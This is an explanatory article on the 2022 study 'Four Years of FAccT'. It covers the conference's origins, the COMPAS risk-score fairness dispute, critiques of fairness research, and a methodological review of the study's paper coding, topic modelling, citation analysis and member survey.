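# "Four Years of FAccT": the 2022 study of a fairness conference's research, impact and community

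## The conference and why its members studied it, 2014–2021

The Association for Computing Machinery's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a yearly academic meeting about computing systems and their effects on people. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Benjamin Laufer, A. Feder Cooper and Jon Kleinberg of Cornell University and Sameer Jain and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University examined the meetings of 2018 to 2021, and they published the results at the conference. They analysed its papers and surveyed 60 people who had written or reviewed papers for it or helped organise it. They found that the papers concentrated on fairness in machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) and dealt much less with regulation and governance. Respondents credited FAccT with exposing its members to other disciplines, but generally thought its research had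 had less practical effect than they had expected. Some also worried about peer review, inclusiveness and the influence of industry.

### From a workshop to a conference

FAccT grew out of FAT/ML, a series of workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. The first took place in Montreal in December 2014, as part of the machine-learning conference now known as NeurIPS. It responded to a 90-day review of "big data" that President Obama had called for early that year. The resulting report warned that automated decisions could discriminate even where nobody intended it. In their outline, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers took up this warning and asked programmers how a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) could stay accurate while losing its discriminatory bias, and which formal properties of a classifier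 count as fairness. They hoped that some of these problems would lend themselves to "novel computational solutions", a hope that critics later attacked.

*Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) traces the workshops through two other large computer-science conferences, ICML and KDD, up to 2018. By then the organisers had started their own conference, which met at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. FAccT (2018) announced 17 peer-reviewed papers, six tutorials and more than 450 attendees, with funding from the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook Research, among others. One of the two prize papers measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fairer and provided an algorithm for balancing the two. The other was a case study of risk prediction in the child protection service of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

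The conference was first called FAT*, with the asterisk, a programmer's wildcard, signalling a wider range than machine learning alone. For the Barcelona meeting in January 2020, the organisers widened that range by adding one track for the social sciences and humanities and another for law. A member of the social sciences and humanities track's committee, writing in *Look out for the FAT*2020 CfP* on the AoIR mailing list, described FAT* as primarily a computer science and law conference that was now responding to critical scholarship from other fields. Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, also reported on the first CRAFT sessions, a programme for critique and community discussion outside the research papers. One session dealt with when not to design, build or deploy a system.

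The new name came out of a year-long process with community input. According to FAccT, the change was meant to promote greater inclusion and followed the 2020 meeting. But the by-laws in FAccT (2023) date the change to 25 January 2020, a couple of days before that meeting opened.

### Three values and one risk score

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Judges in many US courts see such scores when deciding on release, treatment or sentence. In 2016, reporters at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what those defendants later did.

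Fairness in this case concerns who bears the software's mistakes. In *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's reporters found that the software erred about equally often for black and white defendants, but in different directions. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants scored above the low-risk band. Among people who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low-risk score. According to ProPublica, Northpointe replied that the test sorted both groups correctly at roughly the same rate. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later reported that a processing error had raised the two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the reporters' main criticism still stands.

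Both parties appealed to group fairness, the requirement that a system's outcomes or errors be similar, by some measure, across social groups. They had picked different measures, and some of these measures conflict mathematically. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. Suppose also that a high score is equally predictive in both groups, with 60% of the people who get one going on to reoffend, and that 60% of reoffenders in each group get one.

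- In the first group 30 reoffenders have high scores. They are 60% of the high scorers, so there are 50 high scorers, and 20 of them do not reoffend. That is 20 out of 50 harmless people, a false positive rate of 40%.
- In the second group 12 reoffenders have high scores, out of 20 high scorers. The other 8 come from 80 harmless people, a false positive rate of 10%.

Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of high scorers who reoffend, and *s* the share of reoffenders with a high score. Then the false positive rate is *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*). If *s* and *v* are the same for two groups and *p* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the score produces no false positives. Kleinberg, who co-wrote the 2022 study, had published a general result of this kind in 2016 with Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. The mathematics establishes that the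 measures conflict, but not which one a court should give up.

Transparency concerns whether people can see how a score is calculated. Northpointe derived its scores from 137 questions and did not publish the calculation. It told ProPublica that the formula included factors such as education and employment, but it kept the rest as a trade secret, so defendants had little basis for challenging their scores.

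Accountability is harder to define. Shin describes a paper from the 2020 meeting in which M. Wieringa called the term vague and broke it into parts: who must give an account, to whom, about what, by which criteria and with what consequences. If a judge detains a defendant based on a mistaken score, for example, the judge, the county and Northpointe have each played a part. Someone has to decide which of them must answer for it, to what body, and what happens if the answer is poor.

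### Credit and criticism

People in the field disagreed about what this work had achieved. Laufer and colleagues cite books and surveys by scholars such as Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt, Alexandra Chouldechova and Aaron Roth, who credited the community with bringing disciplines into contact and raising awareness of the legal and moral side of technical work. Barocas and Chouldechova were not detached observers, since Barocas had chaired the first conference and Chouldechova had co-written one of its prize papers. Others repeatedly warned that a few narrow topics, above all mathematical definitions of fair outcomes, were taking up attention that the governance of AI needed.

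In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticized how fairness researchers used abstraction, a basic habit in computer science of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out everything else. These researchers had treated fairness as a property of the technology described in this way. Selbst and colleagues argued that only a socio-technical system, such as a court, can be fair or unfair. A socio-technical system includes a technology and the people and institutions that build it, use it and are affected by it.

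They named five traps and illustrated most of them with court risk scores. In the framing trap, a developer promises that, at given thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage, but judges follow the tool's recommendations only part of the time. If they override it more often for one group than for another, the promise may be worthless even though the software hasn't changed. The portability trap is moving a tool from one court to another, or from hiring to bail, without accounting for differences in what each setting considers fair. In the ripple effect trap, the tool changes the institution that uses it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, and a dangerousness score can lead them to favour the purpose of punishment it quantifies over others, such as rehabilitation.

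The formalism trap applies most directly to the definitions of fairness above. Under US law, firing a worker because of race is illegal, but firing the same worker for another reason may be legal. The outcome is the same in both cases, so no measure of outcomes can distinguish them. The last trap is solutionism, in which someone who starts from a technology and keeps adding social context never asks whether to build it.

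Selbst and colleagues proposed a fairly mild remedy. Designers should draw the boundary of a system around at least one social element as well as a technical one, and say where the boundary lies. They called most individual papers in the field excellent on their own terms. They were also insiders. At the 2019 meeting, where the paper appeared, danah boyd was a general chair and two other co-authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, sat on the executive committee, according to FAccT's *ACM FAT* 2019 Committees*. They argued from reasoning and examples, asserting without a count that almost all papers proposing definitions of fairness drew the boundary too narrowly.

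The warnings about neglected topics that Laufer and colleagues cite include *The Seductive Diversion of Solving Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 essay by Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum. It criticises work on bias as a diversion, whereas Selbst and colleagues criticise its abstraction. Better modelling of courts and judges would help with abstraction, but even a perfectly unbiased COMPAS could distract from larger questions, such as whether courts should score defendants at all.

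Benthall, in *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018*, made a related complaint after attending the first conference, which struck him as full of well-meaning people looking for "technical band-aids" for systemic social and economic problems. Few of the papers criticised large technology companies directly, and more of them were about software in city government. He gave the example of Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial facial recognition performed worse on women and on darker-skinned people, and worst on darker-skinned women. Some of the companies responded by improving their products, which part of the audience saw as a victory for accountability, while others found it hard to celebrate a more effective tool for surveillance. Benthall was reporting one visitor's impressions, and he also praised several papers.

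### Researchers as their own subject

Benthall also relayed Michael Veale's suggestion that the conference add an R to its name, for reflexivity. Laufer and colleagues took the idea of reflexivity from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described it as "objectifying the subject of objectification". Scholars ordinarily count, interview and classify other people. Bourdieu wanted them to study themselves with the same methods, to reveal the assumptions and values they bring to their work. On this view, scholars can start by stating their sympathies, but they must also collect evidence about their field as they would about any other group.

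A detailed description suited the dispute, in which critics and defenders were often colleagues and most claims were general impressions. The authors wanted to give the community a basis for discussing where the conference should go, and they thought the description might serve as an example for other young fields. Researchers within FAccT had already been calling for more reflexive handling of data.

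"Four Years of FAccT" begins with a positionality statement, in which its authors say how their backgrounds may have shaped their research. The practice was familiar at FAccT. The Berkman Klein Center's *Your Guide to BKC @ ACM FAT* 2020* (2020) defined positionality, for a tutorial at that year's meeting, as the social and political context behind a person's "unique but partial understanding of the world".

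Laufer and colleagues disclosed that two of the five were senior and three junior, and that they varied in gender, ethnicity and national background, but all identified as liberal, progressive or left-wing. All worked at US universities, and some had worked in industry. Three had sustained involvement in FAccT research. The group generally thought well of the conference but had started out convinced that it needed a wider range of topics, political views and kinds of research.

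Belonging to the community helped the authors in some ways. People who know a literature can tell a paper about auditing from one about explanation, and they know which omissions are worth asking about. The authors' standing also gave them access to members who were willing to answer a long questionnaire, and the authors said it made them more careful with those members' concerns.

The five researchers' affection for the conference, and careers partly tied to it, could soften their verdict. But they also expected to find narrowness, which could make the verdict harsher, because they had to decide which labels to put on papers and which questions to ask. Their main open questions, for instance, asked members for the most important criticisms of FAccT but not for its achievements. Cooper, one of the five, had already published *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off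 Research* (2021) with Ellen Abrams, which criticised work that treats fairness and accuracy as competing goals. One of the two prize papers of 2018 was about that trade-off. All five were also on the left and may not notice which values are missing from a conference whose politics resemble their own, a limit they acknowledged. There is no reason to assume that these pressures cancel out. Evidence that depends less on the researchers' judgement is better protection, and the study has more of it for some questions than for others.

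Laufer and colleagues asked what topics, methods and datasets FAccT papers dealt with (themes), which values lay behind the papers and which were missing (values), how far the research had influenced scholarship and the outside world (impact), and how members judged the conference's practices and culture (community). To study themes, they read and labelled the papers and statistically analysed their wording and citations. To study values, they used both the papers and survey answers. They relied on the survey for impact and community, so those findings are the opinions of the people who chose to reply.

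## What the papers of 2018–2021 were about

In September 2021 Laufer and colleagues downloaded the proceedings of the conference's first four years, which contained 224 items, 186 of them full-length papers and 38 extended abstracts. Many of the abstracts described tutorials, performances and community sessions, but some stood in for research papers. The 2021 call for papers allowed authors to print only an abstract, which left them free to publish the full text in a journal of their own discipline. An analysis of only the full-length papers therefore probably misses some work from fields where journals count for more than conferences.

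### Labels attached by hand

Laufer and Heidari coded the papers from their full text, meaning that they read them and attached labels in order to count and compare themes. They started with the three topics in the conference's name and took subtopics from its past calls for papers. After trying the list on a fifth of the collection, they added a fourth topic, long-term impact, which includes feedback loops, polarisation and people changing their behaviour to get a better score. A paper received every label that fitted it, so a study that audited hiring software for racial bias could count under both fairness and accountability.

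Fairness came up in 69% of the items, transparency and accountability in 26% each, long-term impact in 17%, and other topics, such as privacy, in 31%. By field, 61.3% were science and engineering, 29.7% humanities, social sciences and arts, 11.3% philosophy, and 9.9% law. These percentages are consistent with a total of about 222 items, so the coders seem to have labelled the extended abstracts too.

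About a third of the papers (32.9%) used qualitative empirical methods such as interviews, and 18.9% used quantitative ones such as randomised experiments. At least 48% used neither, which makes sense for a literature with many new algorithms and proofs. The qualitative labels also included critical reviews of existing scholarship, so the share of papers that involved interviews or observation was probably well below a third.

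Most fairness papers were about differences in outcomes between social groups, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Few were about fair procedure, such as whether a defendant can see and contest a score. Papers on accountability mostly proposed forms of self-governance, such as technical auditing tools or industry standards. For COMPAS, that would mean its maker, Northpointe, checking the product against a professional code. The papers contained little about regulation or its enforcement. Regulation would mean a public body with the power to make Northpointe publish its formula or withdraw the product.

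The coders had a label for policymaking and regulation, but another label combined auditing with compliance and liability. A software tool for audits and a legal argument about who should pay damages could both fall under that second label, so the finding about enforcement depends more on the authors' reading of the papers than on the label counts.

The list of labels was also weighted toward fairness. It had eight subtopics for fairness, five for accountability and three for transparency, so a paper had more ways to count as fairness research. Because the subtopics came from the calls for papers, the coders were partly measuring the conference against its own description of the field. The calls for FAT* 2018 and ACM FAT* 2019 both listed fairness first among their topics. The coders had no label for teaching or for technological change driven by activists, though the 2021 call invited work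 on both.

Researchers usually check coding by having two people label the same texts separately and reporting how often they agree. Laufer and colleagues do not report an agreement rate or say whether both coders read every paper. This matters most for fine distinctions, such as auditing versus professional standards. It matters much less for fairness's lead, since fairness would still have about twice the share of transparency or accountability if a quarter of its labels were wrong.

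### The same few datasets

The coders also recorded the data each paper used. Only 23 papers (10.3%) used original empirical data, while 75 used a ready-made dataset. The three most common datasets were all public. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) found the same three in the same order in a larger collection of 558 fairness articles. They selected the articles by words in their titles, from seven conferences and a range of workshops between 2014 and June 2021. FAccT was one of the seven conferences, so the two counts overlap.

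| Dataset | Whom it describes | What a program tries to predict | Share of the 75 FAccT papers | Uses in the 558 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Respondents to a US population survey of March 1994 | Income above $50,000 | 18.7% | 118 |
| COMPAS | Defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013–2014 | A new booking into jail within two years | 17.3% | 81 |
| German Credit | People to whom a bank in southern Germany lent money in 1973–1975 | Payment of every instalment on time | 10.7% | 35 |

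The datasets vary a lot in size. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) lists 48,842 records for Adult Income, 18,610 for COMPAS and 1,000 for German Credit.

Adult Income, COMPAS and German Credit are poor guides to the world outside the data. Predicting income from census answers has little obvious use, and Fabris and colleagues point out that results on Adult Income are very sensitive to the arbitrary $50,000 threshold. COMPAS records arrests rather than offences, so if police arrest one group more readily than another, an algorithm can pass a fairness test on the data and still be unfair to the people it scores. In German Credit, one code covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced, so researchers can't tell a borrower's sex from it. They kept using it to compare men and women for years after a corrected description came out.

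Fabris and colleagues attribute the popularity of these datasets to their use in early, influential work, which gave later researchers good reason to test their methods on the same data. The datasets also record sensitive attributes, and the outcome is more common in some groups than in others, which is when measures of fairness conflict.

Still, FAccT papers made limited use of them. The percentages correspond to 14, 13 and 8 papers, so at least 40 of the 75 used none of the three. The small number of papers with original data is a stronger sign that the research was distant from practice, although a paper on law or philosophy may not need a dataset.

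### What the wording shows

A topic model is a statistical method for finding sets of words that tend to occur together and treating each text as a mixture of those sets. It doesn't use a list of labels, so it is a partial check on the coding. Laufer and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, which ignores word order and works roughly as follows.

1. The authors took the 186 full papers, removed mathematical notation and tables of numbers, and cut the text into chunks of 200 words. They then took out words too common to be informative and dropped any chunk with fewer than 20 words left. This gave them 7,149 chunks.
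2. They chose a number of topics, and the program assigned every word in every chunk to one of them at random.
3. The program then went back over the words one at a time. It reassigned each word by weighing how much of the chunk already belonged to a topic against how common the word was within that topic. Suppose 60 words of a chunk belong to topic A and 20 to topic B, and that "parity" makes up 1% of A and 0.1% of B. The weights are 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 and 20 × 0.001 = 0.02, so "parity" goes to A with a probability of about 97%.
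4. It repeated this many times over the whole collection, until words that keep company had gathered in the same topics. The authors read the resulting word lists and named them.

The method doesn't determine the right number of topics, so the authors trained models with 19 to 23 topics, inspected the results and kept the one with 22. One of its topics, which consisted of words such as "may", "should" and "possibly", outweighed all the others, and they left it out of their chart.

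Among the remaining 21, fairness and machine learning were the most prominent. Fairness appeared as four topics, which the authors named algorithm, optimization, sensitive attributes and representation. Typical words were "optimal" and "cost" for optimization, and "parity" and "protected" for sensitive attributes. Representation was less technical. Its words included "moral", and its highest-scoring paper was Gianclaudio Malgieri's study of what "fairness" means in the EU's data protection law. Legal and philosophical writing therefore accounted for part of the prominence of fairness in the model.

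According to the model, accountability became more prominent each year from 2018 to 2021, and law, social science and ethics also grew. The yearly chart doesn't show by how much, because the authors rescaled each topic against its own four-year average and spread. A topic that rose from 1% to 2%, 3% and 4% of the text would look the same as one that rose from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40%.

### What the citations show

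A citation community is a set of papers that cite one another more than would be expected by chance. To find these communities, Laufer and colleagues built a network of FAccT papers and the papers that cited them or were cited by them. They then searched for the division of the network with the highest modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside communities minus the share expected by chance.

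Take six papers that form two triangles, with a single link joining one triangle to the other. There are seven links, and six lie inside a triangle, a share of 6/7. For the chance share, count the ends of the links. Seven links have 14 ends, and each triangle has seven of them. If the ends were paired at random, both would land in the first triangle with a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and likewise for the second, which makes 1/2 in total. The modularity, *Q*, is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. Moving one of the two connecting papers into the other group lowers *Q* to about 0.12, and putting all six papers in one group gives 0. The method therefore prefers the two triangles. In general,

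*Q* = sum over communities of [*L*/*m* − (*D*/2*m*)²],

where *m* is the number of links in the network, *L* the number inside a community and *D* the number of link ends attached to its members.

This version doesn't account for who cites whom. "Four Years of FAccT" therefore uses a directed version from Leicht and Newman's *Community structure in directed networks* (2007). In that version, the expected number of citations from one paper to another is the first paper's references times the second paper's citations, divided by all citations in the network. Suppose a network has 1,000 citations, and it includes an obscure paper with 40 references and 2 citations and a famous one with 10 references and 20 citations. The expected number of citations is 0.8 from the obscure paper to the famous one, but only 0.02 in the other direction. A citation from the famous paper to the obscure one is much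 more surprising, so it counts as stronger evidence that the two belong together.

The direction of links can matter a great deal when finding groups in a network. Leicht and Newman tested an artificial network of 32 points in which only the direction of the links separated two groups. A method that ignored direction failed to find the groups, while theirs misplaced one point. On a real network of 1,225 political blogs, however, the two methods gave very similar results.

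The authors named each community after the most common words in its papers' titles. Fairness and machine learning was one of the largest, and explainability (work on giving people understandable reasons for a program's output) was about the same size. Another large community mixed social science, ethics and accountability, and its most-cited paper was Selbst and colleagues' paper on abstraction. The rest of the top ten were bias in word embeddings (numerical representations of words), bias in computer vision, privacy and security, recommender systems, search advertising and news media, racial disparities, and strategic responses to algorithms.

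Laufer and colleagues thought it significant that fairness and machine learning formed one community rather than two. But the citation network extended well beyond the conference, and only three of the most-cited papers in its ten communities had appeared at FAccT. A community could be large because many people outside FAccT published on its subject, and machine learning is a very large field. The citations are therefore a better guide to which literatures FAccT papers were connected to than to how many FAccT papers dealt with each.

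Both citation databases had gaps. The Semantic Scholar data included no FAccT papers from 2021, and the AMiner data was missing many citation links. The two gave very similar results, which is reassuring. But the published map uses the Semantic Scholar data, so it cannot confirm growth in law and ethics up to 2021, although the authors suggest it does.

### Did fairness and machine learning dominate?

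Fairness ranks at or near the top in the papers' coding, wording and citations. The study authors' judgement affected all three measures, but in different ways. The words "fair" and "fairness" appear in four topics that a program assembled without the list of labels, so a slant in that list can't explain their presence there.

The evidence on machine learning is weaker. The coding measures the share of papers in science and engineering, but that category also includes papers on privacy or website design. So the finding depends mainly on the topic model and the citation network, and the network overrepresents large outside fields.

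Laufer and colleagues also write that the focus on machine learning and quantitative fairness displaced discussion of policy and governance. Their counts don't show this displacement, and accountability and law were becoming more prominent over the period. It is also impossible to tell from published papers whether people weren't writing about regulation or reviewers were rejecting such work. ACM FAT*'s call for the 2020 meeting gave an acceptance rate of 25% for the first two conferences, so about three quarters of the submissions from those years are missing from the record. The first explanation would call for recruiting authors more widely, and the second for changing peer review.

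### Counting moral words

The authors also looked for moral values in the papers' vocabulary. Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, traces people's moral judgements to five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The Moral Foundations Dictionary lists words for each, divided into virtues and vices. A program counted the occurrences of these words in the FAccT papers by category and found 48,473 in total.

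| Foundation | Virtue words | Vice words | Most frequent virtue words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 12.0% | 4.7% | health, protect, help, share, care |
| Fairness | 35.0% | 18.5% | fair, trust, equal, law, justice |
| Loyalty | 19.1% | 0.04% | group, community, company, organization, united |
| Authority | 18.2% | 0.6% | order, protect, respect, rank, police |
| Sanctity | 2.4% | 1.4% | body, organic, religion, clean, faith |

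Laufer and colleagues rejected a face-value reading of the dictionary results, which would suggest that FAccT authors valued loyalty and authority more than care. The dictionary includes "group" because people talk about loyalty to their group, but in these papers the word usually appears in discussions of group fairness. It includes "protect" because people defer to an authority that protects them, but a "protected group" in this literature is one that discrimination law covers. Other words on the list may be misleading for the same reason: "order" occurs in "in order to", "respect" in "with respect to", "rank" in work on search engines, and "united" in a country's name.

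The shares add up to about 112%, which is too far over 100% for rounding to explain. Some words were probably counted twice, since "protect" appears under both care and authority. Laufer and colleagues cite version 2.0 of the dictionary, which *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes as giving each word a single category. Either that description is inexact or Laufer and colleagues used a different list.

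Other researchers have found the method unreliable in general. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues compared versions of the dictionary in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) and found that the original and version 2.0 shared only 281 words, less than half of the original and about 14% of version 2.0. Version 2.0 lists "father" under authority and "mother" under care, so posts that mention a father score higher on authority. *MFTCXplain* (2025) cites evidence that methods using all of a person's words, such as topic models, predict that person's moral concerns better than counts of openly moral words do.

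Laufer and colleagues found that FAccT papers centred on care and fairness, the two moral foundations that earlier research associates with liberal cultures, and called this result suggestive. They had no comparison group, such as ordinary computer science papers, and a conference with "fairness" in its name would score high on fairness words whatever its authors valued. A paper attacking fairness metrics adds as much to the count as one proposing them. Laufer and colleagues also used the dictionary to list values that FAccT had neglected, including dignity, freedom, spirituality and respect. But "respect" was one of the five most common authority words in the papers, so listing it as neglected depends on setting the count aside and judging what the word meant there.

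## What members said about impact and the community

Laufer and colleagues also used an online questionnaire to ask people about FAccT's values, effects and culture. This avoids guessing at values from word counts, but the answers depend heavily on who chose to reply.

### The survey and its respondents

The authors discussed draft questions with their research groups in two sessions and then ran seven pilot interviews, in which people thought aloud while filling in the form. After the first four interviews, the authors removed ambiguities and limited the form's length. The last three led only to small changes in wording. Interviewees didn't know that FAccT had once had a track on security and privacy, and the question about it confused them so much that the authors dropped it. The survey therefore has no rating for privacy research.

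The final form took less than 15 minutes. Every question was optional, and answers were anonymous by default. The authors didn't pay anyone, because they thought payment might look disdainful and bias the sample. Only three people volunteered for longer interviews, so the authors dropped the interviews, partly to protect the volunteers' privacy. The authors therefore had little chance to ask respondents what they had meant.

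The researchers emailed 918 people and 60 replied, a response rate of 6.5%. According to the main text, the 918 were authors, reviewers and organising committee members from 2018 to 2021, but according to an appendix, the form went to every FAccT author with a public email address. The replies fit the main text better, because only 39 respondents said they had been authors, while 36 had been reviewers and 12 organisers, with overlaps. Unless many authors skipped the question, the list included people who had never published at the conference.

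On either description, the list left out people who had only attended the conference and authors whose papers FAccT had rejected. These people had the most reason to complain about peer review or to feel excluded.

Forty-four respondents (75%) claimed expertise in science or engineering and 23 (39%) in the humanities, social sciences or arts; some claimed both. Of the 55 who answered a question about disadvantage, 23 said they belonged to a marginalised or disadvantaged group.

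Of the 54 respondents who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal", none chose "conservative" or "libertarian", and the rest wrote in their own answer, most often "socialist". The form offered only those three labels and "other", so anyone to the left of "liberal" had to write something in, and "liberal" means different things in the United States and in much of Europe. Still, the respondents leaned the same way as the five authors. The survey can't show whether the whole community does too or whether conservatives were less likely to reply.

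### Values to add

Thirty-six people answered the question about moral or social values that FAccT should take up. Laufer and colleagues sorted the answers into 19 entries:

- some about the individual, such as agency, privacy, dignity and respect, and freedom
- some about living together, such as care, solidarity, loyalty, participation and community service
- some about the conduct of research, such as reproducibility and reflexivity
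- others about particular problems, such as safety, sustainability, misinformation and intellectual property

The authors' dictionary analysis had also identified dignity, respect and freedom as neglected values. The survey is better evidence of that neglect because respondents named the values themselves. But the authors don't report how many people named each one, so a value on the list may have come from a single person.

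Respondents also wanted broader ideas of justice, equity and trustworthiness. Some asked for research on power and capitalism, and some for room for non-Western values, including indigenous ones. Others wanted ways to settle conflicts between values, such as those between individual and collective interests. Some also called for the field to move from principles to practice, or for AI experts to be taught ethics.

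### Exposure to other disciplines, and peer review

"Four Years of FAccT" gives a mean and a standard error for two of its 1–5 ratings. The standard error estimates how much a mean would typically vary between random samples of the same size. Exposure to other disciplines had a mean rating of 3.95 and a standard error of 0.190. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval of about 3.6 to 4.3.

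| Question | 1 means | 5 means | Answers | Mean | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far has FAccT exposed its members to ideas from other disciplines? | Very low exposure | Very high exposure | 58 | 3.95 | 0.190 | 3.6–4.3 |
| How has the mix of reviewers' backgrounds affected the quality of peer review? | Severely impeded it | Significantly improved it | 55 | 3.11 | 0.229 | 2.7–3.6 |

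The interval for exposure is entirely above 3, the neutral midpoint, so respondents on average thought FAccT had done well at this. The interval for peer review includes 3, so it is compatible with a slight harm, a slight benefit or no effect on average.

Although the average answer was near neutral, respondents disagreed sharply about mixed reviewing if the published standard error is right. A standard error is the spread of the answers (their standard deviation) divided by the square root of their number, so the spread for peer review was about 0.229 × √55, or 1.7 points. Answers distributed evenly over the five points would have a spread of only 1.4. To reach 1.7, at least about three in five respondents must have picked 1 or 5. That would be unusual for a question like this, so the published figure may be an error. Laufer and colleagues found no apparent link between these answers and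 people's background or expertise, which counts against a simple split between engineers and social scientists, although with 55 answers they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Neither interval corrects for who chose to reply. If the other 860 people on the list had rated exposure at 3.5 on average, the mean for all 918 would be about 3.53, below the bottom of the interval. People who care enough to reply may like the conference more than others do, or they may have more complaints, and the survey can't show which.

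The authors also asked for a 1–5 rating of the quality of the ready-made datasets that FAccT papers use, but their paper doesn't report the results.

### Topics and domains

Respondents then rated five research topics, which the authors had condensed from the tracks in past calls for papers. The topics included algorithm development, evaluation of data and algorithms, community-based approaches, and philosophy, history and culture. Respondents scored each topic on the intellectual merit of past FAccT work, the broader impact of that work, and how far FAccT should prioritise the topic in future. The form used the US National Science Foundation (NSF) definitions, under which merit is a contribution to knowledge and broader impact is benefit to society.

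Algorithm development scored fairly high on merit but much lower on impact and priority, where it ranked behind three of the other four topics. Respondents seem to have regarded new fairness algorithms as good research that had done less for society and deserved less of FAccT's future attention. Fairness dominated the papers of those years, so this criticism applies to much of what the conference had published.

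Philosophy, history and culture scored comparatively low on all three measures. "Four Years of FAccT" suggests that respondents may have thought philosophers had better places to publish. If so, a low score for priority would not mean that they thought the work was worthless. The form had no "unfamiliar" option for topics, so an engineer with no opinion about philosophy papers had to skip the question or guess.

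Respondents rated seven areas of application only on their broader impact, and could answer "unfamiliar" for these. Criminal justice and hiring had the highest averages, and healthcare was close enough that "Four Years of FAccT" groups the three together. Social media and social services averaged lower, and internet advertising and education were lowest, even though FAccT had given education its own track in 2020.

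These scores may partly reflect how well known a subject is. Reporters had made the COMPAS dispute in criminal justice famous, so a respondent could give that field a 5 without knowing of any court that had changed its practice. Social services was in the lower group even though one of 2018's prize-winning papers had studied risk prediction in a child protection service.

### What counts as impact

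When asked how FAccT should define impact, many respondents were content with the NSF's definitions. Others thought impact too subjective, or too hard to measure for a whole field. Laufer and colleagues sorted the remaining suggestions into nine categories:

- public awareness and understanding of the issues
- education of AI experts
- influence on policy, including companies' standards for software and data
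- concrete benefits for the communities that a technology affects
- translation into practice, for example as open-source software
- support and participation from those communities
- changes in the concepts that scholars and decision-makers use
- reach across academic disciplines
- political consequences, including harmful ones

The categories can conflict. Suppose researchers publish a free tool that tests hiring software for racial disparities, and a vendor uses it to show that its product passes. That counts as translation into practice. If the vendor then cites the result to argue against regulation, the case also fits one respondent's fear that companies would adopt technical methods as "empty and detrimental solutionism". Academic reach is closer to what the NSF calls intellectual merit. Two people could agree on every fact about a line of research and still score its impact differently,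 and an average of their scores would hide the disagreement.

### Three barriers

Laufer and colleagues saw a gap between what members cared about and the broader impact of some of the work. To explain it, they used the open-ended answers about criticisms of FAccT and ways to improve it, and grouped the obstacles into three categories.

**Insularity.** Respondents complained that FAccT failed to "address actual problems with impacted communities", and one linked this to an echo chamber. Several objected that researchers kept improving technologies without questioning their use, a form of the solutionism that Selbst and colleagues had warned about. Suggested remedies included working with practitioners and "street-level bureaucrats" (officials such as caseworkers who apply rules to individual people) and recruiting a wider range of authors, reviewers and attendees through direct outreach and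 financial help.

Some respondents found FAccT's research too narrow. One called technical approaches to fairness a very narrow version of what the word means in law, policy and society. Some feared "fair-washing", in which an organisation uses a narrow definition of fairness to excuse what it already does. Another couldn't remember reading a FAccT paper without some connection to machine learning. Respondents also found the conference too American. One wrote that its conversations assumed familiarity with values and ways of speaking that are much more prominent in the US than elsewhere, and urged FAccT to make researchers who don't speak that way feel welcome.

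**Unsettled concepts.** "Four Years of FAccT" calls this barrier "ontology". One respondent thought that FAccT used basic terms such as "AI" and "algorithm" incoherently. Two researchers could both call for an audit of an algorithm but want different things, if one means only the formula behind a risk score and the other includes the judge who reads the score. Another respondent criticised technical papers that took too little care over their mathematical assumptions. Some recommended more conceptual work that draws on science and technology studies, the study of how society and technology shape each other.

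All three explanations are plausible, but the form asked for the most important criticisms of FAccT, not the causes of low impact. Some respondents did blame the narrow focus for the limited effect. In other cases, the link between the criticism and low impact came more from the authors. They also use phrases such as "a number of respondents" instead of counts, so it is unclear how many respondents held each view.

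### How much the survey can say about impact

"Four Years of FAccT" concludes that impact fell short of members' expectations, but this is partly an inference from the weaker scores and written criticisms. Respondents rated impact from very low to very high and did not have to say what they had expected.

"Four Years of FAccT" states that it doesn't try to describe how people had used the research in practice. That would mean picking a set of papers and finding out, for example, whether a company changed its hiring software after an audit, or whether lawmakers relied on a paper when drafting a rule. Researchers may know little about either, because a company can adopt a method without telling its inventors and a regulator can borrow an idea without citing it. A low score could therefore mean that the research had little effect or that its effects were hard for university researchers to see.

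Members have some reason to rate their own field generously, so lukewarm scores from them carry more weight than the same scores from outsiders would. But the survey may have attracted people with grievances, and there is no way to tell which bias was stronger. The ratings are reasonable evidence that a group of committed insiders was disappointed, but weak evidence about what had happened in courts, companies and legislatures.

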